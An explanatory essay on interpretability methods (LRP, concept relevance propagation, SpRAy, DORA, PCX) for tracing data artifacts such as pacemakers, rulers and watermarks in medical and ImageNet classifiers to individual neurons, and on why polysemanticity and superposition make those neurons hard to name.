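# Why Neurons That Carry Data Artifacts Are Hard to Name

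## Artifacts, neurons and the numbers that explanations report

A neural network that classifies images sometimes reaches the right answer by relying on something irrelevant, such as a watermark or a ruler in the picture. Researchers can often find the part of the network that responds to the irrelevant feature, but it is identified only by a number, not a name. For example, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, trained a network to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on 28,878 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. In these data, patients with cardiomegaly have pacemakers more often than healthy patients do. When the researchers computed which parts of the network contributed most to the answer "cardiomegaly", a unit listed as neuron #436 scored high across most of the typical cases. Although they could inspect every weight in the unit, they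 wrote cautiously that it "appears to focus on artifacts such as the considered pacemaker".

### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a feature of the data that is unrelated to the task but correlates with the class the network has to predict. The correlation is spurious because it results from how people collected the images and need not hold elsewhere. A scanner's watermark is a clear example. A pacemaker is a less clear one, since a doctor can learn something about the patient's heart from it. But a pacemaker is not an enlarged heart, and a network that relies on pacemakers may miss enlarged hearts in patients without one. Pahde and colleagues also count such features as artifacts. Their example is the ink that dermatologists put on skin, which has a medical meaning but no causal effect on the diagnosis.

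Artifacts are not always easy to distinguish from legitimate features. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found that one image classifier recognised boats mostly by the water underneath them, which is where boats are normally found. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, prefer the broader word "confounder" because it also covers things like background colour and object size, which are not usually called artifacts.

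An experiment by Pahde and colleagues shows how much damage a hidden spurious correlation can do. They made a second version of the X-ray data in which they brightened 10% of the cardiomegaly images and none of the others, so an artificially brightened training image always meant cardiomegaly. The network trained on this version (a VGG16, a standard image classifier with 13 convolutional layers) was right on 83% of unaltered test images, the same as a VGG16 trained without the added brightening. When the researchers brightened every test image, accuracy fell to 52%, and the share of X-rays without cardiomegaly that the network misclassified as showing it rose from 7% to 58%. Ordinary testing would not have caught this. Delzer and Bender point out that test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlation, so a network that exploits it looks accurate.

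Some artifacts, such as a band-aid, a ruler or a timestamp, occupy one region of an image. Others, such as a change of brightness or a bluish tint, affect every pixel, including the ones that show the heart or the skin lesion. One of the correction methods that Pahde and colleagues tested needs a mask marking where the artifact is, so they left that method out for the brightened X-rays, which had no distinct region to mask. An artifact can also have a position in time. In heart recordings, they inserted a constant high value into the first second of one electrode's signal.

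### What the number refers to

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each value it receives from the layer below by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. In a convolutional network, "neuron" usually means a channel, also called a filter. A channel has one small set of weights, which the network applies at every position of the image to produce a grid of values. Neuron #436 in the X-ray network is a channel.

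The number 436 is the channel's position in the array where software stores the layer's channels. The order of the channels doesn't affect the network's output, because the next layer only forms sums over them, and a sum is the same in any order. Swapping channels 436 and 12, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, would produce a network that gives identical answers for every X-ray, but the neuron that appears to respond to pacemakers would now be #12. Since the order is arbitrary, there is also no reason to expect channels 435 and 437 to have anything to do with pacemakers.

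A number alone therefore does not identify a neuron without the model, the layer and the position it refers to. For example, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) give an example from channel 274 of the layer "features.28" in a particular copy of VGG-16, a channel they associate with fur.

The X-ray study itself reports some of these addresses inconsistently. Pahde and colleagues place #436 in the tenth convolutional layer in their text, but the figure caption, if its items are read in order, places it in the twelfth. Both layers have 512 channels, so both have a channel 436. Elsewhere they give #910 and #499 as the neurons for the dark rim that a microscope leaves around skin images, while the caption gives #979 and #543. #910 and #499 also appear as the neurons for a timestamp in a different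 network. These look like ordinary copying errors. They are easy to miss because a wrong number looks as plausible as the right one, whereas most readers would have noticed "timestamp" written in place of "microscope".

### Activation and relevance

A neuron's activation is the value it takes on a given input. For a channel, this is a grid of values, which researchers usually reduce to one number by taking the maximum or the sum. Activation measures how strongly the neuron responds, but not whether that response affected the model's output. Depending on the later layers, the same response can raise a class's score substantially, lower it or leave it unchanged.

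Relevance is a score for that second thing: how much a neuron contributed to a particular output on a given input. There are several ways to compute it. The one behind most of the work on artifact neurons is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the network's output score for a class and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer (its activation times the connecting weight), let $z_j$ be the sum of all contributions to $j$, and let $R_j$ be the relevance that $j$ has already received from above. Then neuron $i$ receives from $j$ the amount

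$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j ,$$

and its total relevance $R_i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds into. In words, each neuron hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they put in.

Suppose that three neurons, and nothing else, feed into the score for "cardiomegaly":

| Neuron | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share of the score | Relevance |
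|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4/8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6/8 | 6 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2/8 | −2 |

The three relevances add up to the score, 4 + 6 − 2 = 8. Neuron A is the most active, but B is the most relevant, and C has negative relevance because it lowered the score. Relevance depends on the class as well as on the neuron and the image. If B's weight to another class were −1, the same activation of 2 would give it a relevance of −2 for that class.

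At this last step each neuron's relevance equals its contribution, so the division only makes a difference from the next layer down. Suppose B's activation of 2 came from two lower neurons, with D contributing 1.5 and E contributing 0.5. B has 6 units of relevance to pass down, so D receives 1.5/2 × 6 = 4.5 and E receives 1.5. If D also feeds into A, it receives a share of A's 4 units as well. Repeating this down to the input gives every pixel a score, and drawing the scores as colours over the image produces a heatmap.

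The plain rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, and the shares are 50 and −49 times the relevance being distributed. Bach and colleagues give the usual remedy, which is to add a constant that increases the size of the denominator. With a constant of 1, the shares shrink to about 4.5 and −4.5, but some relevance is lost. They also give a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately. A relevance score therefore depends partly on which version of the rule the analyst picked, whereas an activation does not.

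This line of work goes back to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which used a heatmap to show that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The watermark was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse". The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that is not a neural network, so it had no neurons to identify and the heatmap alone exposed the problem.

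A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but often not what about them mattered. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, the heatmap for a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, highlights the bird's head. The reason could be the colour of the red stripe, its shape, the black eye, or some mixture. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), separates these by restricting LRP to one neuron at a time. The backward pass runs as before until it reaches the layer of interest, where it keeps the relevance of the chosen neuron and sets that of every other neuron in the layer to zero. It then continues down to the pixels. In the example above, choosing B means keeping its 6 units and discarding A's 4 and C's −2, and (under the plain rule) the resulting heatmap adds up to 6. For the woodpecker, this gives one heatmap per channel. The heatmaps for channels 10 and 187 both highlight the head,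 while others highlight the dotted plumage of the body.

The same method shows that channels can be active on the same images but play different roles in classifying them, a difference that activations alone would not reveal. In a variant of VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues looked at four channels that all become active on pictures of buttons or keys. On a remote control, the two channels associated with round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, while one associated with keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a laptop, the pattern was almost reversed. The fourth channel was active on both but had little relevance to either classification; the model used it mainly to recognise typewriters.

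### Example images, and reading a concept off them

None of this shows what channel 10 responds to, so researchers look at example images, the inputs on which the neuron is most active or most relevant. To select by activation, they run a collection of images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and keep the few with the highest activations, perhaps eight or twelve. The selection depends on how they reduce the channel's grid of values to a single number. The sum tends to favour images in which the feature appears in many places, while the maximum favours images with a single strong instance, which can be hard to spot if it is small.

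Achtibat and colleagues introduced relevance maximization, which follows the same steps but sorts images by the neuron's relevance for a chosen class. It returns images where the neuron helped produce that answer. They tested it on a picture of a safe with a text watermark printed across it, where several channels had high relevance in the watermarked strip. Example images chosen by activation suggested that these channels respond to white strokes. Examples chosen by relevance showed that the network mainly used the channels for white strokes in written characters, a description much closer to "watermark".

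Because relevance depends on the class, one neuron can also have several sets of examples. Channel 361, one of the watermark channels, has examples with faint overlaid writing for classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", but its examples show whiskers for "puma" and the web for "spiderweb". I doubt that the neuron has a single meaning.

In the last step, a person looks at the examples, usually cropped to the region that the neuron's heatmap highlights, and works out what they have in common. The answer is a concept, meaning a property of inputs that a person could recognise and name, and which the network may represent. The name "fur" for channel 274 came from looking at twelve image segments in this way. Achtibat and colleagues say such names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the examples.

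Papers in this field often call the neuron itself a "concept", as Pahde and colleagues do with "concept #436". It helps to keep the two apart, because a neuron is a component that anyone can locate and measure, while a concept is somebody's hypothesis about what makes it respond. The method that singled out #436 comes from *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023). They assign one concept to each neuron, partly for simplicity, but note that a concept can also correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so no single word can describe them adequately.

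The hypothesis also rests on little evidence. A dozen examples come from the very top of a ranking that may include many thousands of images, and they don't show what the neuron does on the rest. They depend, too, on which images the researchers searched. If those X-rays had contained no pacemakers, #436 would still have had top-ranked examples, and a person looking at them would have had to give the neuron a different name.

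## How an analysis traces an artifact to a numbered neuron

The convolutional layers of a VGG16 have 4,224 channels between them. Checking a dozen example images for each would mean looking at about 50,000 images, so analysts first use a computer to narrow the search, usually by looking for behaviour that stands out. If a network recognises most enlarged hearts by their outline and some by a pacemaker, the pacemaker cases, and the neurons that matter in them, should differ measurably from the rest. Pahde and colleagues, who found neuron #436, tried several methods based on this idea.

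### Four medical datasets with planted artifacts

A search for unknown artifacts is hard to grade because nobody knows what it should find. Pahde and colleagues therefore added one artifact of their own to each of four medical datasets, which already contained rulers, pacemakers and other artifacts. They added it to only one class, and to only a fraction of that class's examples.

| Dataset | Examples | Planted artifact | Share of the class affected | Accuracy on normal test data | Accuracy with the artifact in every test example |
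|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 25,331 | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope | 20% of melanomas | 87% | 28% |
| HyperKvasir (digestive tract) | 10,662 | Timestamp | 10% of "disease" images | 97% | 62% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 28,878 | Raised brightness | 10% of cardiomegaly images | 81% | 44% |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 21,837 | Constant signal in the first second of one lead | 50% of left ventricular hypertrophy recordings | 96% | 94% |

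The accuracies on the image datasets are for a ResNet50, a common 50-layer image classifier, and those on the heart recordings are for a one-dimensional relative of it. The researchers also trained VGG16 networks and vision transformers (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on the three image datasets.

The networks learned the planted shortcuts. With a black circle on every test image, the skin network classified 85% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, up from 2%. In the heart recordings, noise raised the share that the network wrongly assigned to left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened wall of the heart's main pumping chamber) from 0% to 43%, although accuracy fell by only two points. These two figures are compatible if accuracy is averaged over all 23 conditions in the dataset, because the noise mainly affects the answer for one of them.

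Planted artifacts of this kind are harder to find than the backdoors that attackers put into training data, as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) explains. An attacker stamps a pattern on images of other classes and changes their labels, so only the pattern fits the new label. In the skin data, the melanoma is still there next to the black circle. The network can use both, which makes the artifact's influence weaker and less conspicuous.

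### A map of neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Pahde and colleagues pick one class and one layer. For the skin network, they took melanoma and the output of the third of the network's four blocks, which has 1,024 channels. LRP gives each channel a grid of relevance scores for each melanoma image, and they keep the largest value in the grid. This produces a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. A tiny invented version, in which the last two images contain a ruler, might look like this:

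| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 3 (ruler) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Image 4 (ruler) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |

The next step compares the neurons by their columns. If $r_i$ is the column of neuron $i$, the cosine distance between two neurons is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i \rVert \, \lVert r_j \rVert} .$$

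Columns with the same proportions have a distance of 0, and columns that never have relevance on the same image have a distance of 1. The distance between A and B is 1 − 48/(5 × 10) = 0.04. The distance between C and D is also 0.04, and the distance between A and C is 1.

Neuron D counts as close to C even though its scores are about a fifth as large, because the cosine distance ignores overall size. Two neurons separated by a small distance therefore matter for the same images, but one may matter much less. They may also respond to different things. If every ruler in the data lay next to an ink mark, a ruler neuron and an ink neuron would have nearly identical columns.

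A layer of 1,024 neurons has 523,776 pairwise distances, which is far too many to read. Pahde and colleagues pass them to UMAP, an algorithm that draws each neuron as a dot on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. In their notation the whole calculation is

$$E = \mathrm{emb}(d_p(D_l)) ,$$

where $D_l$ is the table for layer $l$, $d_p$ computes the distance between every pair of columns, and $E$ holds the coordinates of the dots. A plane cannot preserve half a million distances, so the drawing is useful for deciding where to look but not for measuring how different two neurons are.

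Finally, someone picks out groups of dots that lie apart from the main cloud, either by eye or with an outlier-detection algorithm, and opens the example images of the neurons in each group. Until then, the analysis has involved only numbers, and nobody knows whether a group has anything to do with rulers.

On the melanoma images, one outlying group responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. The researchers repeated the analysis for two benign classes. For benign keratosis, a harmless growth, they found groups for reflections and for rulers, and the ruler neurons were the same ones as in the melanoma map. For ordinary moles, the groups were rulers, white hairs or lines, and band-aids. Drawing a separate map for each class was important because, with all the classes in one table, the neurons would tend to group by the lesion type they help to recognise, and an artifact used within one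 class would be harder to see.

The method also assumes that the network has more neurons than it needs, so that several respond to each concept and form a visible group. If only one neuron responded to rulers, it would be a single dot among a thousand and hard to notice.

The idea of mapping neurons this way comes from *Reveal to Revise* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That paper describes a loop in which the analyst finds a weakness, labels the affected images, corrects the network, tests it again, and repeats these steps until no further weakness turns up.

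### Comparing neurons by what excites them

A neuron's relevance depends on the class, so a map based on relevance does too. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) instead compares neurons by activation alone. It collects the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly, and counts two neurons as similar if each also responds strongly to the other's inputs. Watermarks have little in common with the animals and objects that an image classifier is supposed to recognise, so a neuron that detects watermarks should have few close neighbours.

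The image that activates a neuron most strongly can be misleading, so Bykov and colleagues avoid relying on it alone. In their example, the output neuron for "Siberian husky" in a small ResNet activated most on a picture of a dogsled with several dogs, and it also activated strongly on images with snowy backgrounds. To get a more varied sample, they divide the dataset into equal blocks and take the image from each block that activates the neuron most. Alternatively, they generate images from scratch, adjusting each one step by step to make the neuron's activation as high as possible, which lets them search a network for artifacts without its training data.

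Pahde and colleagues applied this method to the melanoma images and highlighted outlying neurons that responded to rulers and to white hair. Their relevance map of the same layer had also led them to rulers, but its other group was the bluish tint. Some disagreement between the two methods is to be expected. For example, the four button channels that Achtibat and colleagues studied are active on the same pictures, so comparing activations would probably place them close together, although the network uses them to recognise different devices.

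### Comparing images instead of neurons

Reading the same table by rows groups the images by how the network classified them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the paper on the horse watermark, uses this idea. In the original version, each row is a heatmap with one score per pixel instead of one per neuron. A clustering algorithm groups similar heatmaps, so a person can look at a few images from each group instead of checking thousands of heatmaps.

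Two heatmaps are similar only if the relevance falls on roughly the same pixels. A watermark that is always in the same corner meets this condition, but a ruler can lie at any angle on any side of a lesion. Pahde and colleagues saw this difference in the skin data. When they compared heatmaps, the images with black circles formed a cluster, but the images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot. The ruler images formed a cluster only when the researchers compared neuron relevances. The black-circle cluster also became more varied, presumably because the circles no longer had to line up pixel by pixel.

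Anders and colleagues had already used neuron relevances in this way to help make SpRAy practical for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Most earlier applications used datasets with a few hundred images. ImageNet has too many images to look through, and even the clusters are too numerous, so the researchers rank the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate. A person can then start with the most suspicious classes.

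However, SpRAy finds images, not neurons, so an analyst who has found a cluster of ruler images still needs to work out which of the 1,024 channels made them similar.

### Prototypes of a class

The method of Dreyer and colleagues, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), connects groups of images to neurons. It takes all the rows for one class and assumes that they fall into several clouds, each with its own centre and spread. The mathematical form is a Gaussian mixture,

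$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i) ,$$

where $\nu$ is the row of relevance scores for one image, $\lambda_i$ is the weight of cloud $i$, $\mu_i$ is its centre and $\Sigma_i$ describes its spread. The weights add up to one, and the analyst decides in advance how many clouds to fit.

Each centre is a prototype, which gives every neuron's average relevance for one way of recognising the class. With two clouds, the prototypes in the invented table would be (3.5, 7, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3.5, 0.7). The images nearest to the second prototype show rulers, and its largest entry belongs to neuron C, so an analyst can see that neuron C matters for the images with rulers. Neuron #436 was found this way.

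The prototypes also give a baseline for new images. Subtracting the prototype from an image's row shows which neurons contributed more or less than usual.

Dreyer and colleagues also tried fitting activations, but relevance separated the classes better. They illustrate this with eight cat-like classes from ImageNet, whose images overlap more when plotted by activation than by relevance. They say this is because relevance leaves out features that the network detected but didn't use for the class in question.

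The method also works on artifacts that nobody planted. In ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found prototypes for cats in cartons or buckets, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves and lynxes behind fences. Other prototypes revealed labeling errors. For example, one prototype for the class "tiger cat" consisted of tigers, and one for the class "lacewing", an insect with net-like wings, consisted of a butterfly called the Leopard Lacewing.

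### The neurons that turned up

Pahde and colleagues' clearest result concerns the noise they planted in some of the heart recordings. Neurons #125 and #180 were in an outlying group on the map of neurons, and PCX gave both high relevance in the one prototype whose recordings began with that noise. Both methods therefore identified these two neurons, and the researchers knew which recordings they had altered.

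For the timestamp, the paper's text lists neurons #60, #499 and #910 of a ResNet50, and the figure caption also lists #499 and #910. It is unclear which neurons in the skin network respond to the black circle, because the text lists #499 and #910 but the caption lists #979 and #543. The timestamp caption describes the images as "no disease", although the researchers planted timestamps only in "disease" images.

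The evidence for #436 is weaker than for the two noise neurons. Images with pacemakers appeared in several prototypes instead of forming their own, and #436 was relevant to most of the prototypes for cardiomegaly, so it might respond to something besides pacemakers. But the map of neurons at the tenth convolutional layer also had an outlying group whose example images showed pacemakers, and SpRAy found a clear cluster of X-rays containing them.

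Sometimes one method found neurons for an artifact and another did not. HyperKvasir images without disease often show the endoscope's insertion tube. In a VGG16, PCX produced a prototype whose images contained the tube, but none of the neurons listed for it was related to tubes. The map of neurons for the same layer contained a coherent group that responded to tubes, although the group was not a clear outlier.

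PCX's most worrying miss was a shortcut in a vision transformer trained on the images with timestamps. PCX showed no prototype that relied mainly on the timestamp, only ones that differed in medically valid features. Yet the network's accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when every test image had a timestamp. PCX may have missed the shortcut because, as Pahde and colleagues warn, neurons in the last layer of this design are harder to interpret. Their activations can be negative as well as positive, and the size of an activation does not indicate how much of a feature is present.

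The planted artifacts may also make success look easier than it would be in practice. Someone who doesn't know what to expect might miss a timestamp in a handful of small crops, even though a person who had just stamped timestamps onto a thousand images would recognise it.

### Artifacts too common to stand out

SpRAy, DORA and the map of neurons all direct attention to outliers, but a network can rely on an artifact too often for that reliance to stand out. If 5 of the 100 recordings in a class contain noise, clustering the recordings shows a group of 95 and a separate group of 5. If 50 contain noise, it shows two groups of the same size, and neither is an outlier.

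Half of the heart recordings in the affected class contained noise. SpRAy grouped these recordings into a coherent cluster, but the cluster did not look like an outlier. Pahde and colleagues suggest this may be because the noise was so common. The same could happen with neurons if a large part of a layer responds to an artifact, because those neurons would make up much of the map and no longer look like outliers.

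It is less clear how often this hides the neurons, because the paper is inconsistent. In the main text, Pahde and colleagues say the timestamp and the ECG noise may not show up clearly as outlying neurons. In the appendix, however, they report an outlying group of neurons for the noise. For the timestamp, they report a coherent group of neurons and a clear outlier cluster of images. A high rate also can't explain every case, since only 10% of the "disease" images had a timestamp. Planting the same artifact at several rates would have tested the explanation directly, but they used one rate per dataset.

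In extreme cases, the confounder and the class almost always occur together, so the rare images are the ones that break the pattern. Delzer and Bender worked with small datasets of this kind. They used SpRAy to group the images and found that it struggled with both the imbalance and complex features. They still chose it because they knew of no broadly suitable alternative apart from labelling by hand.

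PCX is less sensitive to the problem because it describes every cloud, common or rare, and it gave the noisy heart recordings their own prototype. However, this makes more work for the analyst, who has to look through all the prototypes, not just the strange ones.

### Watermark filters in an ImageNet model

Achtibat and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a single suspicious picture, the safe with a watermark across it. They gave it to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band in the middle of the image, where the watermark was. They then used CRP to rank the channels of a late layer, "features.30", by their relevance inside that band. The top six were channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486.

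This is much simpler than comparing every neuron with every other, and it works even if the artifact is rare. But somebody has to notice something odd in a picture first.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the network used these channels. They set the outputs of the 20 channels with the highest relevance in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. They found that the watermark channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, so it must also have relied on other features of the image.

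Switching channels off is better evidence than a relevance score alone, because the researchers changed the network and observed what happened. But the experiment covers only one picture, and the effect of any single channel is hard to isolate because each one was switched off after others were already off.

The researchers then started from channel 361 and looked for other classes in which it was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks in images of screws and mosquito nets, among other things. Some of the writing was too faint to see easily, which may be why nobody had removed it from the dataset. The search needed only the channel's number, so it worked even though no single name fits channel 361.

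### From the number to a name

Each of these methods gives an analyst a neuron's number, a relevance score, and some example images, but a person has to name the neuron. Naming failed for the brightened X-rays because Pahde and colleagues found the relevant neurons hard to interpret, even though they knew how they had altered the images.

A person also has to decide whether the feature they have named is an artifact. Pahde and colleagues want medical experts to review outlying behaviour, because it can be clinically valid but rare. One of their own results needs such a review. PCX produced a prototype for ordinary moles that relied on red skin, with high relevance for neurons #1147 and #1737. Red skin might reflect how some clinics photograph their patients, or it might be medically informative, and the relevance scores would look the same either way. More generally, Anders and colleagues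 note that calling a feature an artifact often depends on what an expert expects the model to use.

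## Why one neuron rarely stands for one artifact

A neuron is easy to name if it responds to only one concept and no other neuron responds to that concept. Often neither condition holds. The table below shows an invented two-neuron layer in a network that classifies skin images. Each entry is a neuron's activation when a concept appears alone and at full strength.

| | Ruler | Ink mark | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|
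| Neuron A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Neuron A is polysemantic because it responds to both rulers and hair. The representation of hair is redundant because hair activates both neurons. The layer also shows superposition, which means it represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Here, two neurons represent three concepts, and the direction for hair, (0.7, 0.7), overlaps with those for the other two concepts.

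This causes problems for an analyst who has only a neuron's number. Someone who uses neuron A to collect images with rulers will also collect images with hair. Someone who switches off neuron A to test whether the network relies on hair may see little change, because neuron B still responds to hair. An image with both a ruler and an ink mark gives the activations (1, 1), which look like a large amount of hair, so this encoding works only if rulers and ink marks seldom appear together.

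Researchers have known about the problem of polysemantic neurons for about a decade. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and credits Olah and colleagues with popularizing it a year later. Their best-known example is a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

### How many concepts fit into a layer

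Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles. A concept stored along one then doesn't affect a reading taken along the other. A layer with $m$ neurons can hold at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, but it can hold far more directions if they are allowed to overlap slightly.

To see why, give each concept a direction by tossing a coin for every neuron, with a weight of $+1/\sqrt{m}$ for heads and $-1/\sqrt{m}$ for tails. Every direction then has length 1. The overlap between two directions (their dot product) is an average of $m$ random signs, which mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a large overlap:

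$$P(|w_i \cdot w_j| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2} .$$

With $N$ concepts there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps by $\varepsilon$ or more is below $N^2 e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is at most 1 as long as

$$N \le e^{m\varepsilon^2/4} ,$$

so for any such $N$, some sequence of coin tosses gives $N$ directions that all overlap by less than $\varepsilon$. For a layer with 1,024 neurons and a maximum overlap of 0.2, $N$ is about 28,000.

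Storing the concepts is only useful if later layers can read them back. If concept $i$ is present with strength $f_i$, the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, and a reading along the direction of concept $j$ gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \ne j} f_i \, (w_i \cdot w_j) .$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. If $k$ of them are present at full strength, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. Ten concepts in a layer of 1,024 neurons produce interference of about 0.1, small next to a true reading of 1. If all 28,000 were present, the interference would be about 5 and the reading would be useless. So a layer can hold many more concepts than neurons, but only if each image contains few of them.

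A later neuron can also remove small interference by subtracting, say, 0.3 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero. Most absent concepts then read as exactly 0, but a concept that is present reads as roughly 0.7 instead of 1. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off.

If directions were chosen by coin toss, every neuron would respond equally strongly to all 28,000 concepts, and naming any neuron would be hopeless. Neurons in real layers are more selective than that. The calculation shows only that a layer has room for that many concepts, not whether training uses that room.

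### The toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out. One of them receives a list of 20 numbers, each standing for the strength of one concept. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the 20 numbers into 5 hidden units and then rebuild the list:

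$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each concept in this network was 70% as important as the one before, where importance is the weight given to errors in that concept.

When every concept was always present, the network stored the five most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other fifteen. As the concepts became rarer, the network began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important concepts. When the concepts were very rare, it stored all of them in superposition. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU stored only the top five, however rare the concepts were.

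The smallest version has two concepts and one hidden unit. Suppose grass pushes the unit's value, h, up and a watermark pushes it down. Then ReLU(h) recovers the grass and ReLU(−h) recovers the watermark. Both readings are exact when only one concept is present, but when both are present at equal strength, the concepts cancel and both readings are zero. Shi and colleagues find that as the two concepts become rarer, the share of their variation that a ReLU fails to recover shrinks towards zero, while any purely linear reading misses at least half of each concept's variation.

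Elhage and colleagues varied how rare two concepts were and how important the second was compared with the first. Depending on these two factors, the network ignored the second concept, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole unit, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

The experiment shows that training can produce superposition without anyone building it in. It is weaker evidence about image classifiers, because the data were synthetic and the concepts occurred independently of each other. The researchers themselves say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most research on superposition has also assumed rare, uncorrelated concepts, whereas an artifact is a problem because it correlates with something.

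### Mixing by accident

A neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own. For example, two neurons might represent two concepts with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are orthogonal, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between directions rather than by what single neurons respond to.

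Lecomte and colleagues proposed another way neurons can come to represent several concepts, usually called incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, and a neuron's initial weights may happen to suit several concepts at once. According to the summaries in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), this can make neurons polysemantic even when the layer has enough capacity to keep the concepts separate.

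Concepts can share a neuron by accident even in a wide layer. If 100 concepts each settle on one of 1,024 neurons at random, a given concept has about a 9% chance of sharing its neuron, and about five pairs of concepts will share one, although more than 900 neurons remain unused. Real training doesn't assign concepts at random, so these figures are only illustrative. Adding neurons would make accidental sharing rarer without ending it, whereas superposition should disappear once the layer has a dimension for every concept worth storing.

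### How grass can hide a watermark

Whatever caused the mixing, its effect on an analysis can be severe. Consider an invented neuron with the activation

$$a = 1.0 \times \text{grass} + 0.8 \times \text{watermark} .$$

An analyst runs 10,000 images through the network. Of these, 2,000 contain grass, at strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 100 others contain a watermark at strength 1. Every watermark image has an activation of 0.8, and a fifth of the grass images, about 400, have a higher one. The top 30 images show only grass, so the analyst names the neuron "grass". The top 100 and the top 300 would also show only grass.

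The neuron's name depends on a small difference between two weights. If the weight for the watermark were 1.0 instead of 0.8, the 100 watermark images would lead the ranking, and the analyst would call it a watermark neuron without suspecting that it also responds to grass.

Watermark images reappear among the top examples when the search is limited to the class that contains them. Suppose a class of 500 images includes all 100 watermarked images and another 80 that contain grass. About 16 of those 80 have an activation above 0.8, so the other 14 places in the class's top 30 go to watermark images. If the class instead consists of indoor objects with no grass, all 30 show the watermark. Relevance maximization has a similar effect because it also picks examples for a chosen class.

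Another option is to look further down the ranking. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) repeat Fong and Vedaldi's advice to inspect images from several levels of activation, so that extreme cases don't dominate. In the example, the images ranked roughly 401 to 500 all contain the watermark. But a random sample of 30 from the 2,100 images that activate the neuron would contain, on average, only one or two watermarks, which a viewer could easily dismiss as noise.

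### Evidence that concepts spread over neurons

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found no difference in interpretability between single neurons and random directions. If that were true in general, there would be no more reason to study neuron #436 than an arbitrary mixture of all 512 channels in its layer. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also cite later studies in which the activations of individual neurons often track recognisable concepts, so the 2013 result doesn't settle the matter.

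In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi started with a concept and asked whether a single channel or a weighted combination of channels represents it better. The combination did, according to the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023). Some advantage is almost guaranteed, since a single channel is a combination in which all the other weights are zero. The important measure is the size of the advantage on images that were not used to choose the weights. Even a large advantage would not show that the network itself uses that combination.

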